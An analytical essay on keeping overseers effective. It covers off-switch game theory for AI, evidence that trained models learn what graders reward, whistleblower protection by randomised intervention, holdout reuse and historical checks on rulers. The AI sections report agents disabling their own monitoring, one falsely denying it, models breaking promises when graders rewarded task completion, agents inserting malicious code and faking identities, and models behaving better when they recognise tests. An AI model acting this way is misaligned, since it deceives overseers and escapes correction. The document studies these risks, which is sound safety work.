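The robot in the off-switch game should take a press of the switch as evidence that its action was bad, while the safely interruptible agent should learn nothing from an interruption. Learning nothing makes sense only if the designers gave the agent the right reward. If they gave it the wrong one, it will resume the behavior that was interrupted as soon as the interruption ends.

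### An agent that decides when to ask

Overman and Bayati extended the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round the AI chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", while the human chooses to trust it or oversee it:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | the AI's action goes ahead | the AI's action goes ahead |
| AI asks | the AI's action goes ahead | the human can replace the action or shut the AI down |

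In the main version, both players receive the same reward, which falls when the AI does something unsafe, when it asks and when the human oversees. In one experiment, these penalties were 50, 0.1 and 0.1. Asking and overseeing together reduce the reward by 0.2, so if only the current step counts, they are worthwhile when they lower the chance of an unsafe action by more than 0.4 percentage points.

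The main theorem states that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human does not lose by it. The theorem requires that the human get no separate benefit from the AI's asking, and that the game have a "potential", a single quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as either player's own total when that player alone changes what it does. Under these conditions, an AI that gains by playing raises the potential, and the human's total rises by at least as much.

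The theorem is close to a truism when both players have identical rewards, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. It is more informative when their rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per period, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − δ) when the AI chooses to play. With κ = 0.1, this maximum loss is 4 if δ is 0.9 and 40 if δ is 0.99, so over a long future even a small difference in goals can remove most of the guarantee.

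Overman and Bayati tested the idea on language models that used simulated tools such as email and smart locks. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate but doesn't show how a tired or distracted person would respond.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the two sides share a reward, but each knows something the other doesn't. A warehouse robot can tell whether a shelf is damaged, and its human operator knows how much she cares about accidents compared with speed. For an operator who minds accidents, a fast retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, and she would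 let it go ahead.

Suppose the robot sees that the shelf is damaged. Asking the operator reduces the payoff by 100. If she doesn't treat the request as a warning, she will approve the retrieval anyway, so the robot doesn't ask and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it sees damage, she will stop the retrieval. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds accidents, so asking raises the expected payoff by 0.5 × 840 − 100, or 320. Asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 12%.

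The operator can also learn from accidents. With Tong's figures, one retrieval from a damaged shelf is enough to make her intervene next time, even if nothing falls, because a slow, uneventful retrieval is twice as likely with a damaged shelf as with a sound one. She can learn the same thing when the robot asks her. In this game, using the check makes it more effective, because each honest request gives her more reason to oversee the robot later.

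Neither game lets the AI disable the overseer. The AI can avoid a correction by playing, which the human cannot override, but the human keeps the same powers in the next round. The off-switch game does let the robot disable the switch, but it lasts only one round. None of these models covers a long relationship in which an AI could permanently remove the check after its first use, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves the repeated version to future work.

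Overman and Bayati note that in a 2025 version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, private information can lead an agent to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's rewards.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Evidence from actual models is more mixed than the theory. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This tendency, which the paper calls reward-seeking, is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

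To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and faced a task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

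| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. This is good evidence that the later model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. It doesn't show how common this is in released models, which also receive safety training.

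The trained model broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier model in the same condition. A tester who saw only these figures would think that training had made the model more honest. This is worrying for an overseer because correcting such a model may teach it what graders reward without changing what it does when it believes that nobody is grading, or that the grader wants something else.

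Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of this from earlier work by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early method of training models not to secretly pursue another agenda while pretending to be aligned. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

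Reward-seeking does not require a wish to avoid correction, since some models might value approval for its own sake. Others might seek it to protect a different goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The experiment cannot distinguish these motives. But once a grader lost its power over the model, a model that valued approval itself might go on seeking it, while one that was protecting another goal would have no reason to.

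### Avoidance, persistence or better behaviour?

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

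Over-persistence is a plausible explanation because OpenAI had seen it before. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways the company's existing tests missed, and that its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Such an agent might remove a monitor because it obstructed the task, just as it would remove a faulty file lock. Over-persistence explains the false denial less well, though models can also give wrong accounts of their actions without intending to conceal anything.

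The harm may be the same whatever the cause, but the remedy is not. Further tests could help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Conduct toward obstacles unrelated to oversight | Conduct when the model believes nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned to avoid correction | mostly leaves them alone | worse |
| It is too persistent | removes them too | about the same |
| Its behaviour has really improved | leaves them alone | about as good as when watched |

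Comparing versions of the agent from before and after a correction would also help. If the agent began to specifically target monitoring only after the developer had used it to correct the agent, that would suggest the agent had learned to avoid being monitored. OpenAI's two cases include no such comparison, so they are weak evidence that the agents had learned anything from correction.

A British test raises the same question about models that seem to have improved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cyber tests from 25 to 28 July 2026. It found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2026). *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into a public software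 project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute knew of no harm to anyone.

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

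Suppose an older model attacks in 20% of runs and mentions a test in 10%, while a newer one attacks in 8% and mentions a test in 50%. The attack rate seems to have fallen by 60%. But if neither model ever attacks when it mentions a test, the older model attacks in 22% of the remaining runs and the newer one in 16%, a fall of only 28%. The real fall may be even smaller, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

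Another reason to expect newer models to do better in these replays is that the institute chose the scenario because earlier models had failed in it, and newer models may have different weaknesses. Anthropic's audits also search for scenarios in which particular models fail. Anthropic therefore advises caution in comparing failure rates, because a lower rate in another model may only mean that the auditors haven't found the version of the scenario most likely to make that model fail.

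The newer Claude models may well be safer. The replays are reasonable evidence that they attack less in this scenario, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they were sure nobody was testing them. To settle the question, developers would need tests that models can't easily recognize.

### What a developer can do that a board can't

Unlike a board that has dismissed its chief executive, a developer can go back and try again by restoring a version of the model saved before the correction. This undoes what the model has learned in training since then. If the developer also deletes the model's notes, the restored version has no memory of the correction.

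Being able to copy a saved model changes the survival probability, s, of a test. If a continuing agent learns to recognize a test after seeing it once, s is 0 for that agent. But the developer can give the same test to a thousand fresh copies of the saved model, and each one sees it for the first time. The developer can also correct some copies and not others, then compare them. A company can't do this with its chief executive, because it has only one at a time. Models trained later may recognize the test if their training data included a published description of it.

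A developer can also withdraw a model without being forced to bring it back. OpenAI's board had to reinstate Sam Altman after his allies threatened to resign, but the company's long-running model had no such allies. After that model's failures, OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on them, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This correction seems to have strengthened the company's power to correct the model, though OpenAI is the only source for that account.

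Copies can also make correction harder. Shutting down one copy does little to deter an agent if thousands of other copies will go on pursuing its goal. And if training has taught a model to hide a kind of misbehaviour, every copy of that version has learned to hide it.

Restoring an earlier version helps only if the developer knows which version was sound. The o3 models gradually became more sensitive to what the grader would reward during training, so there may be no obvious version to restore. Going back far enough to be safe could also lose most of the abilities the model had gained since.

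## Hiding what triggers an intervention

A developer can make an AI system forget a correction by restoring an earlier version, but nobody can do this to a firm or a minister, so an overseer of people has to limit what an intervention reveals. When a tax office acts on a hidden ledger, for instance, the firm learns that someone probably talked, and it can punish the likely informant and hide the next ledger better.

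Promising informants anonymity often doesn't solve this. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, give the example of two police officers on patrol. If one misbehaves, only the other can have reported it. They also cite research in which stronger guarantees of anonymity did not make people more willing to report wrongdoing. They use their model, published in a journal as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), to look for a policy that works even when the overseen party knows exactly who could have talked.

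### How a responsive policy silences reports

The model has a principal (the overseer), an agent (the overseen party) and a monitor, who sees what the agent does. Take a customs official who may accept bribes and a clerk in the same office who would know about them. They move in this order:

1. The overseer publicly commits to two probabilities, one of intervening after a report and one of intervening after silence.
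2. The official decides whether to take bribes, and tells the clerk how badly he will hurt her if an intervention comes.
3. The clerk reports him or stays silent.
4. The overseer intervenes or not, according to the probabilities it announced. The official sees an intervention but never sees the report.

The official loses something by retaliating and can't undo the intervention that way, so his threat could be a bluff, like the board's threat to dismiss its executive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that the clerk believes the threat, perhaps because the official has a reputation to keep up.

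In one of their illustrations, bribes are worth 5 to the official. An intervention lowers his payoff by 10 if he is corrupt and by nothing if he is honest. The clerk values an intervention against a corrupt official at 4 if she reported him and at 1 if she stayed silent. Each unit of harm he does to her lowers his payoff by 20.

Suppose the overseer intervenes after 50% of reports and never after silence. Every intervention then proves that the clerk reported. The official threatens her with harm of slightly more than 4, so reporting would leave her worse off and she stays silent. The overseer therefore never intervenes, and the official keeps the bribes without having to carry out his threat.

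Now suppose the overseer intervenes after 40% of reports and 10% of silences. Staying silent no longer keeps the clerk safe, so it takes a threat of more than 5 to silence her. The official would also have to carry out that threat in the 10% of cases where an intervention comes anyway. He would lose an average of at least 0.1 × (10 + 100), or 11, by silencing her, and 0.4 × 10, or 4, by letting her report. He therefore lets her report but still takes the bribes, because they are worth 5.

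The overseer can then raise both probabilities by half:

| Chance of intervention after silence | Chance of intervention after a report | What the clerk does if he takes bribes | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | stays silent | takes bribes |
| 10% | 40% | reports him | takes bribes |
| 15% | 60% | reports him | stays honest |

Chassang and Padró i Miquel measure the information content of an intervention by the ratio of the two probabilities. The ratio is infinite in the top row and 4 in the other two rows. They use the term "garbling" for deliberately weakening the link between reports and interventions, and they recommend doing it in two steps. The overseer first lowers the ratio until monitors are willing to report, then raises both probabilities in proportion until reports fall far enough.

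Keeping the ratio fixed also lets the overseer infer from a fall in reports that corruption has fallen. The official's choice between silencing the clerk and letting her report depends only on the ratio, so her reports change only if his conduct does. If monitors report 30% of officials before the overseer scales up and 10% afterwards, corruption must have fallen by at least 20 percentage points. The overseer can't infer the level of corruption from a single count, because she receives no reports both in the top row of the table, where the official has silenced the clerk, and in the bottom row, where he is honest.

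### Interventions against the innocent

To get this protection, the overseer must sometimes intervene when nobody has complained. In the bottom row, 1,000 honest officials would face about 150 needless interventions. With these payoffs, even the effective policy with the fewest interventions must intervene after 50% of reports and about 5% of silences. Nobody takes bribes under that policy, so all of its interventions, about 52 per 1,000 officials, are against honest officials.

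If interventions also hurt honest people, a higher baseline can make corruption worse. Suppose an honest official loses 5 from an intervention, and the overseer intervenes after 60% of reports and 10% of silences. The official then loses 0.5 on average if he is honest. If he is corrupt, he gains 5 from bribes but loses 6 on average from interventions, a net loss of 1, so he stays honest. If the overseer raises the baseline to 30%, he loses 1.5 on average by being honest and does better by taking the bribes. Garbling can also help a malicious monitor, because it hides who made a false report just as well as who made a true one.

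Garbling therefore suits mild interventions such as audits and inspections, but not severe ones such as dismissal, since no board would dismiss one blameless chief executive in twenty to protect its source inside the company.

### Does deniability make people report?

Chassang and Padró i Miquel present a British case as anecdotal evidence. Until 2004, the panel that reviewed the accounts of listed companies investigated only after a complaint. A company under investigation could easily suspect that its auditor, who depended on it for future business, had complained. The panel then began investigating between 180 and 270 companies a year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. The model predicts such a rise, but European accounting standards were changing at the same time.

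A randomized trial gives better evidence. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*) phoned 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi garment plants to ask about harassment by their supervisors. For a randomly chosen group, the survey automatically recorded a complaint for two workers in every ten, whatever they answered. A worker in this group who complained could plausibly say that the survey had recorded her complaint automatically.

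| Type of harassment | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

Leaving workers' teams out of the record, a more conventional kind of anonymity, did not significantly increase reporting. Having the interviewer chat with workers first to build trust did not either.

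The firm can still work out how common harassment is, because it knows the rate at which the survey adds complaints. If a share R of all records are complaints, the share of workers who meant to complain is (R − 0.2)/0.8. With R at 24.6%, that gives about 5.7%, which is the trial's estimate for physical harassment. But the firm can't tell which complaints are real. Of 1,000 workers, about 57 would mean to complain and the survey would add about 189 more complaints, so fewer than one recorded complaint in four would be genuine. The estimated rate is enough to justify training every supervisor, but a recorded complaint is far too weak as evidence to justify dismissing a particular supervisor.

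In an older method, respondents roll a die in private and say "yes" if it lands on certain numbers, whatever the truth. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that many people ignore the die and give the safe answer. Once enough people do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Automatic garbling avoids the problem, but workers have to trust that the surveyors are adding complaints.

The trial is good evidence that deniability makes people more willing to report. It didn't test the next step, scaling up enforcement, so it doesn't show that garbled reports reduce harassment.

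### Testing whether the monitor is looking

The customs clerk learns about the bribes without any effort, but many monitors have to work to find anything out. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) asks how to pay someone for checking when nobody can see whether they checked. An earlier version of the paper describes Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without checking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to check. So she secretly takes money from the till on some nights and pays Bob only when his report matches what she did.

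The same idea works when the thing to be checked is another person's work. An owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work, but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk. Robinson is not told which, and gets paid only if his report matches the instruction. With one instruction in ten to shirk, Rahman's formula gives these payments:

| Friday's secret instruction | How often | Robinson's pay for a matching report |
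|---|---|---|
| Work | 90% | 1.11 |
| Shirk | 10% | 10 |

If Robinson never looks and always reports that Friday worked, he earns 0.9 × 1.11, or 1, on average. If he looks, he earns 2 on average, but looking takes effort he values at 1. Either way he is left with 1, so slightly higher pay is enough to make him look. The owner loses a tenth of Friday's work. Telling Friday to shirk only once in a hundred times would reduce this loss, but the payment for catching him shirking would have to rise to 100.

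The scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what he was told to do, because then Robinson can report it without looking and Friday can shirk unnoticed. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that Rahman's kind of model assumes that the players make no private deals, whereas in theirs randomness is meant to make such deals harder. Secret instructions therefore suit workplaces where the worker and the monitor have little contact.

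Several real overseers run tests of this kind. According to Rahman, America's airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly selected patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand the wallets in.

Such tests can stay effective after repeated use, because an inspector reprimanded for missing a fake bomb still can't tell whether the next bomb will be fake. This depends on the fakes looking real. If every test image showed the same pistol, inspectors would soon learn to look only for that pistol, much as the Chilean fish vendors learned what inspectors would accept.

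### Keeping a test secret while reporting its results

A test can also become less informative because the people it measures keep seeing their scores. Statisticians have studied a case of this that requires no dishonesty. An analyst building a predictive model usually sets aside part of the data, called a holdout set, and checks the model on it at the end. If the model does well on this unused data, it will probably do well in general. But if the analyst keeps adjusting the model after checking it, the holdout set begins to influence the model, and a good score is weaker evidence each time.

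*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading a holdout can become when an analyst also uses it to choose a model. In one experiment, the analyst had 10,000 data points to build a model on and another 10,000 as a holdout. Each point had 10,000 variables of random noise and a random label, so no model could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. The analyst checked each variable on the holdout, kept 500 that seemed related to the label in both sets, and combined them. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout, though its true accuracy was 50%.

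A little luck in each variable is enough to produce this. If 500 unrelated variables each agree with the holdout labels 50.75% of the time by chance, a majority vote among them will agree with the labels about 63% of the time.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. It compares the model's score on the analyst's own data with its score on the holdout, then does one of two things:

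- If the scores are close, it returns the score on the analyst's own data. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, a model that scores 71% on the analyst's data and 70% on the holdout gets the answer 71%. One that scores 63% and 50% might get 51%. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't locate the holdout score by submitting slightly different models until the answer changes.

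In the experiment, this kept the analyst from fitting the noise in the holdout, and the reported accuracy was right to within about 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good model.

The method draws on differential privacy, a way of publishing facts about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. Here it limits how much the analyst can learn about individual points in the holdout, which limits how closely a model can fit them.

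The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of failed checks it allows grows only with the square of that size. Each failed check reveals something about the holdout, so the algorithm limits the number of failures and stops answering when it reaches the limit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative for a wider class of hypotheses, also notes this limit.

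The formal guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. Suppose an analyst wants to ask 1,000 questions, with a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 percentage points of the truth, and a budget of ten failures. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a formula that puts the required holdout at about 17 million data points. The experiment worked well with 10,000, so the method can do better in practice than the proof guarantees, but an overseer who wanted that guarantee would need a very large test.

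### When the tested party wants to beat the test

The guarantee holds however the analyst chooses the questions, even dishonestly, as long as the budget lasts. But someone who would rather have no test can use up a budget of ten failures by deliberately submitting ten bad models, just as someone could commit a trivial offence to make an overseer use up a single-use check. An overseer could limit the damage by giving each party its own budget, or by treating a burst of failures as suspicious. *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015), a University of Pennsylvania press release, suggests that warning users when they are exhausting a dataset could help to expose deliberate manipulation of results.

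Thresholdout works partly because it needs to reveal something about the holdout only when a model fails the check. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs, based on cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions about n data points if the questions come from an adversary who already knows the population the data came from. Adding noise therefore can't keep a service that scores every model accurate indefinitely against such an adversary.

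An AI developer might use the same idea by keeping some safety tests secret and telling the team that trains a model only whether the model's results on them were close to those on the known tests. This could stop the team from gradually fitting the model to the secret tests, even by accident, but it extends the holdout result beyond what Dwork and colleagues proved.

Protecting the holdout would not help if the model behaved differently whenever it recognized a test, as may happen with models whose output mentions being tested. The statistical guarantee holds only if the holdout is a random sample of the situations that matter. If a model misbehaves in 8% of real tasks but in none that it recognizes as tests, a set of recognizable tests will show a misbehavior rate of zero, however well the set is protected.

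### Fairness, trust and abuse

Random intervention treats people differently for the same conduct. If an overseer acts on 40% of reports, 60 out of every 100 officials reported for bribery escape, while others are investigated without cause. Chassang and Padró i Miquel admit that this looks suspect and that governments may prefer to avoid it. They suggest, among other options, acting on every report, so that nobody can accuse the government of protecting corruption. In the customs example, this would add few needless interventions, because the overseer would have to intervene after about 5.4% of silences, compared with 5.2% under the cheapest policy. The official could still silence the clerk with a threat, but he would have to carry it out whenever an intervention came anyway, and on average that would cost him slightly more than the bribes are worth.

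They also suggest adding the noise when the monitor makes the report, as the garment survey did. The overseer then acts on every complaint in its records and never has to ignore one knowingly. It also can't leak which complaints were genuine, because it doesn't know. Participants still have to accept the procedure as legitimate.

Due process is harder to reconcile with garbling. An official under investigation will want to know who made the accusation, and the overseer can't answer without exposing the monitor. The problem is manageable if the overseer uses chance only to choose whom to examine, and bases punishment on what the examination finds. An auditor who finds money missing can show the official the ledger without explaining why she looked at it. But if the only evidence is the monitor's report, the overseer must either expose the monitor or drop the case.

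Randomness also gives a dishonest overseer an excuse. A minister who wants to harass a rival can order an investigation and say that the rival was picked by lottery. If the published rate is 10% and an opposition party has 100 officials, about ten of them should face a random investigation, and 25 would be very hard to explain by chance. But an official who is the only target can't use the rate to prove that he was singled out. An independent body could draw the names and keep a sealed record for a court to inspect later. Tests need a similar record, since a restaurant manager who steals from the till could otherwise claim to be testing Bob.

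The overseer can make its policy public as long as it hides the reason for each intervention. In the whistleblowing model, the overseer announces both probabilities, and the monitor's protection depends on the official knowing that interventions sometimes happen without a report. If the overseer also hides its rates, abuse becomes harder to detect and the monitor's deniability is weaker.

The effect on public support is harder to judge. Protests helped restore the Watergate prosecutor's office because many people thought Nixon was attacking a legitimate investigation. They might have been less willing to defend a prosecutor known to investigate some people by lot. But people are used to random tax audits and airport searches, and may accept them more readily when the burden is small and anyone could be chosen.

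Garbling can protect an informant or a test, but not an overseer whose intervention is public. Yeltsin knew which court had ruled against him, and he could suspend it without needing to know who had brought the case or what the judges had been told.

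## Making it costly to remove the overseer

A penalty for closing Russia's Constitutional Court might have protected its judges from Yeltsin, if it came from someone he could not also remove.

The compliance condition indicates roughly how large such a penalty must be. If a violation is worth 10 per period and δ is 0.9, freedom from a check is worth 90. If the overseer then imposes a sanction of 50, which the party can escape by removing the overseer at once, removal is worth 90 + 50, or 140. The party will leave the overseer in place if it expects to lose at least that much by removing it, for instance because it believes there is a 70% chance that an outsider will impose a penalty of 200. The overseer can then use the check without losing it, and the ordinary test pL ≥ g applies again.

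The outsider needs a reason to impose the penalty and must be able to withstand the overseen party's response. Such an outsider is hardest to find when the overseen party is a ruler with no authority above him.

### Citizens who agree on what counts as a breach

The public is one possible outsider. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can abuse one group as long as the others don't intervene, so limits on his power last only if he expects enough groups to resist together.

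In this invented example, a ruler can seize 3 from one of two groups, A or B. Resisting costs a group 1. If both resist, the seizure fails and the ruler falls. If only one resists, the ruler takes the 3 anyway. The table shows what happens when he targets A:

| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses nothing |
| A gives in | A loses 3, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses nothing |

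B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A expects this and gives in, so the ruler faces no challenge. He can make B even less willing to help by giving it 1 of the 3 he takes from A.

B has a reason to resist if it may be the next victim. Suppose the ruler seizes from one group every period and gives 1 to the other, until both groups resist and end the seizures. With δ at 0.9, B collects 10 in all if it never resists and the ruler always spares it. If B expects to be the victim in half of the later periods, it loses 8 in all by not resisting, but only 1 by resisting now. B should resist if it expects to be the victim in more than about 31% of later periods. The ruler is therefore safest when B believes A will always be the victim.

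Groups that are willing to help each other must also agree on when the ruler has broken a rule. A loses 4 by resisting alone and 3 by giving in, so it should resist only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that B will join. If the rule bans "unreasonable" taxes, B may sincerely think that the ruler has not broken it. A clearer rule leaves less room for disagreement. England's Bill of Rights of 1689, for example, banned a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. The political scientist Gary Cox points out in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) that under this ban, a king who planned to coerce Parliament would have to break the law early, giving his opponents time to organize.

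### Why a ruler might want a council that can depose him

The penalty can also come from the ruler's own supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who needs captains to fight for him and can pay them only after he wins. Once he is in power, he is tempted to keep the money, and captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

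In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects revenue of 90 a year (taking the model's unit of time as a year), and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain will fight only for a promised income of at least 2.5 a year. Thirty captains therefore cost 75 a year, which leaves the ruler 15.

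Keeping his promises is worth 100 to the ruler, after discounting and allowing for the risk of losing later battles. If he stops paying his captains and they can only refuse to fight the next challenger, he keeps all 90 a year until that challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He will therefore cheat, so nobody will join him. But if the captains meet in a council that can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, cheating is worth nothing. They can then trust him, and his prospects on the eve of his first battle are worth 50 instead of 0.

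Myerson compares three arrangements:

| If the ruler cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| only that captain stops supporting him | about 12 captains |
| all the captains hear of it and refuse to fight the next challenger | about 16 |
| all the captains hear of it and depose him at once | about 38 |

A leader competing with rivals who each have 30 captains therefore needs a council that can remove him. This gives the overseen party a reason to protect its overseer that it lacked in the earlier models.

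The council protects only the people its members care about. Myerson notes that a ruler can cheat outsiders without losing his supporters' trust. The supporters must also control who joins them, since a ruler who could freely recruit new captains would have no reason to pay the old ones. A chief executive who fills the board with new allies weakens it in the same way.

### How allies lose the power to rebel

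In Myerson's model, regular challenges from outside keep the ruler dependent on his captains. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, studies a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense. The allies may threaten a coup to deter him, but a coup can fail, so they may let a small power grab pass.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the allies lose 2 from each grab and 20 from a failed coup, and that each grab lowers a coup's chance of success by ten percentage points. If that chance starts at 80%, opposing the first grab has an expected loss of 4, so accepting the loss of 2 looks better. By the fifth grab, the chance is 40% and the expected loss from a coup is 12. The allies lose 10 from the five grabs together, so they should have opposed the first one, but they could not be sure then that more would follow.

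Svolik distinguishes contested dictators, whose allies can still threaten them, from established ones, whose allies no longer can. His book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts how autocrats lost office between 1946 and 2008 when they did not leave through death or a constitutional process. The cause was clear for 303 of them:

| How they lost office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders | 205 | 68% |
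| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are clearly a serious threat to dictators. But the count overstates how often allies can remove one, because it leaves out autocrats who died naturally in office, such as Stalin, and they had often escaped their allies' control. It also doesn't show how many of the 205 coups punished a broken promise, since some plotters just wanted the job.

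Svolik argues that when formal bodies such as party committees meet regularly under known rules, a dictator's allies can more easily notice a power grab. But in Boix and Svolik (2009), such institutions restrain the dictator only while his allies could credibly rebel. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain leaders only when they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to become challengers.

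### Parliament's protection on paper

England's Parliament had both problems in the seventeenth century. It met only when the king called it, and it had no force of its own. Its main hold over him was its power to grant taxes. Charles I dissolved it in 1625, 1626 and 1629, then governed for eleven years without calling another.

Parliament's refusals to give the king money made him less dependent on Parliament. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how these refusals made the Crown look harder for other revenue, and new customs duties almost made the king solvent in the 1630s. The courts were no more secure than Parliament, since James I and Charles I each dismissed a chief justice who had ruled against the Crown.

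Charles had to call Parliament again in 1640 because he needed money for a war with Scotland, and members used that need to protect themselves. The *Triennial Act* of February 1641 required a new Parliament if three years passed without one. The Lord Keeper, a senior royal official, had to swear to send out the election orders if the king did not. If he failed, the peers were to send them. If they failed too, sheriffs and mayors were to hold the elections without orders, and if they did not, voters could hold them on their own. The king also could not dissolve a new Parliament in its first fifty days without its consent.

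In May, *The Act against Dissolving the Long Parliament without its own consent* went further and barred Charles from dissolving the existing Parliament unless Parliament passed a law agreeing to be dissolved. According to the act's preamble, the king needed loans to pay his army and could not get credit until people's fears had been removed. This is close to Myerson's argument, since lenders would trust the king more if he could not dismiss the body that held him to his promises. But Charles accepted the act under heavy pressure, on the same day he agreed to the execution of his minister Strafford.

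The two acts made removing Parliament illegal but gave nobody the means to stop a king who tried. In January 1642 Charles entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five members, who had already fled. By August he and Parliament were at war. North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have failed if the king had started with a standing army.

After the monarchy returned in 1660, a Parliament friendlier to the king replaced the Triennial Act. The 1664 version kept the three-year rule but dropped the list of people who were to act if the king did not. Charles II later broke the rule by calling no Parliament between March 1681 and his death in February 1685. The original list might have prevented this, but nobody ever had to use it, so we can't be sure.

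Charles II and his brother James II also changed the charters of many towns to control whom the towns elected. In the mid-1680s, towns with new charters elected 104 members of Parliament, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party most opposed to the Crown. The rival Tories had mostly supported the king, like group B in the example. Between 1686 and 1688 James turned on them too, and they joined the Whigs to remove him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

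### Money that ran out

After the Revolution, Parliament made itself hard to dismiss by keeping the new king, William III, short of permanent income. Earlier kings had received the customs revenue for life. According to Cox, Parliament granted it to William for six months, then another six, then one year, four years and five years. William's income was about £2.9 million a year, and Parliament could let about £2.2 million of it lapse. Discounted for a year's delay, that potential loss equaled 69% of his income, compared with 7% for James II.

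An expiry date also changed who had to act. Parliament could do nothing until Charles I called it, whereas William lost most of his money if nobody acted. Snapback worked similarly, because the sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.

The threat of losing future income or loans may not be enough to restrain a king in wartime. North and Weingast point out that a king whose survival is at stake cares much less about the future, which lowers δ. They therefore stress rules that bound the king even then. He needed Parliament's consent to change a loan's terms and could no longer dismiss judges at will. They also think the removal of two kings, Charles I and James II, made the threat of removing another credible.

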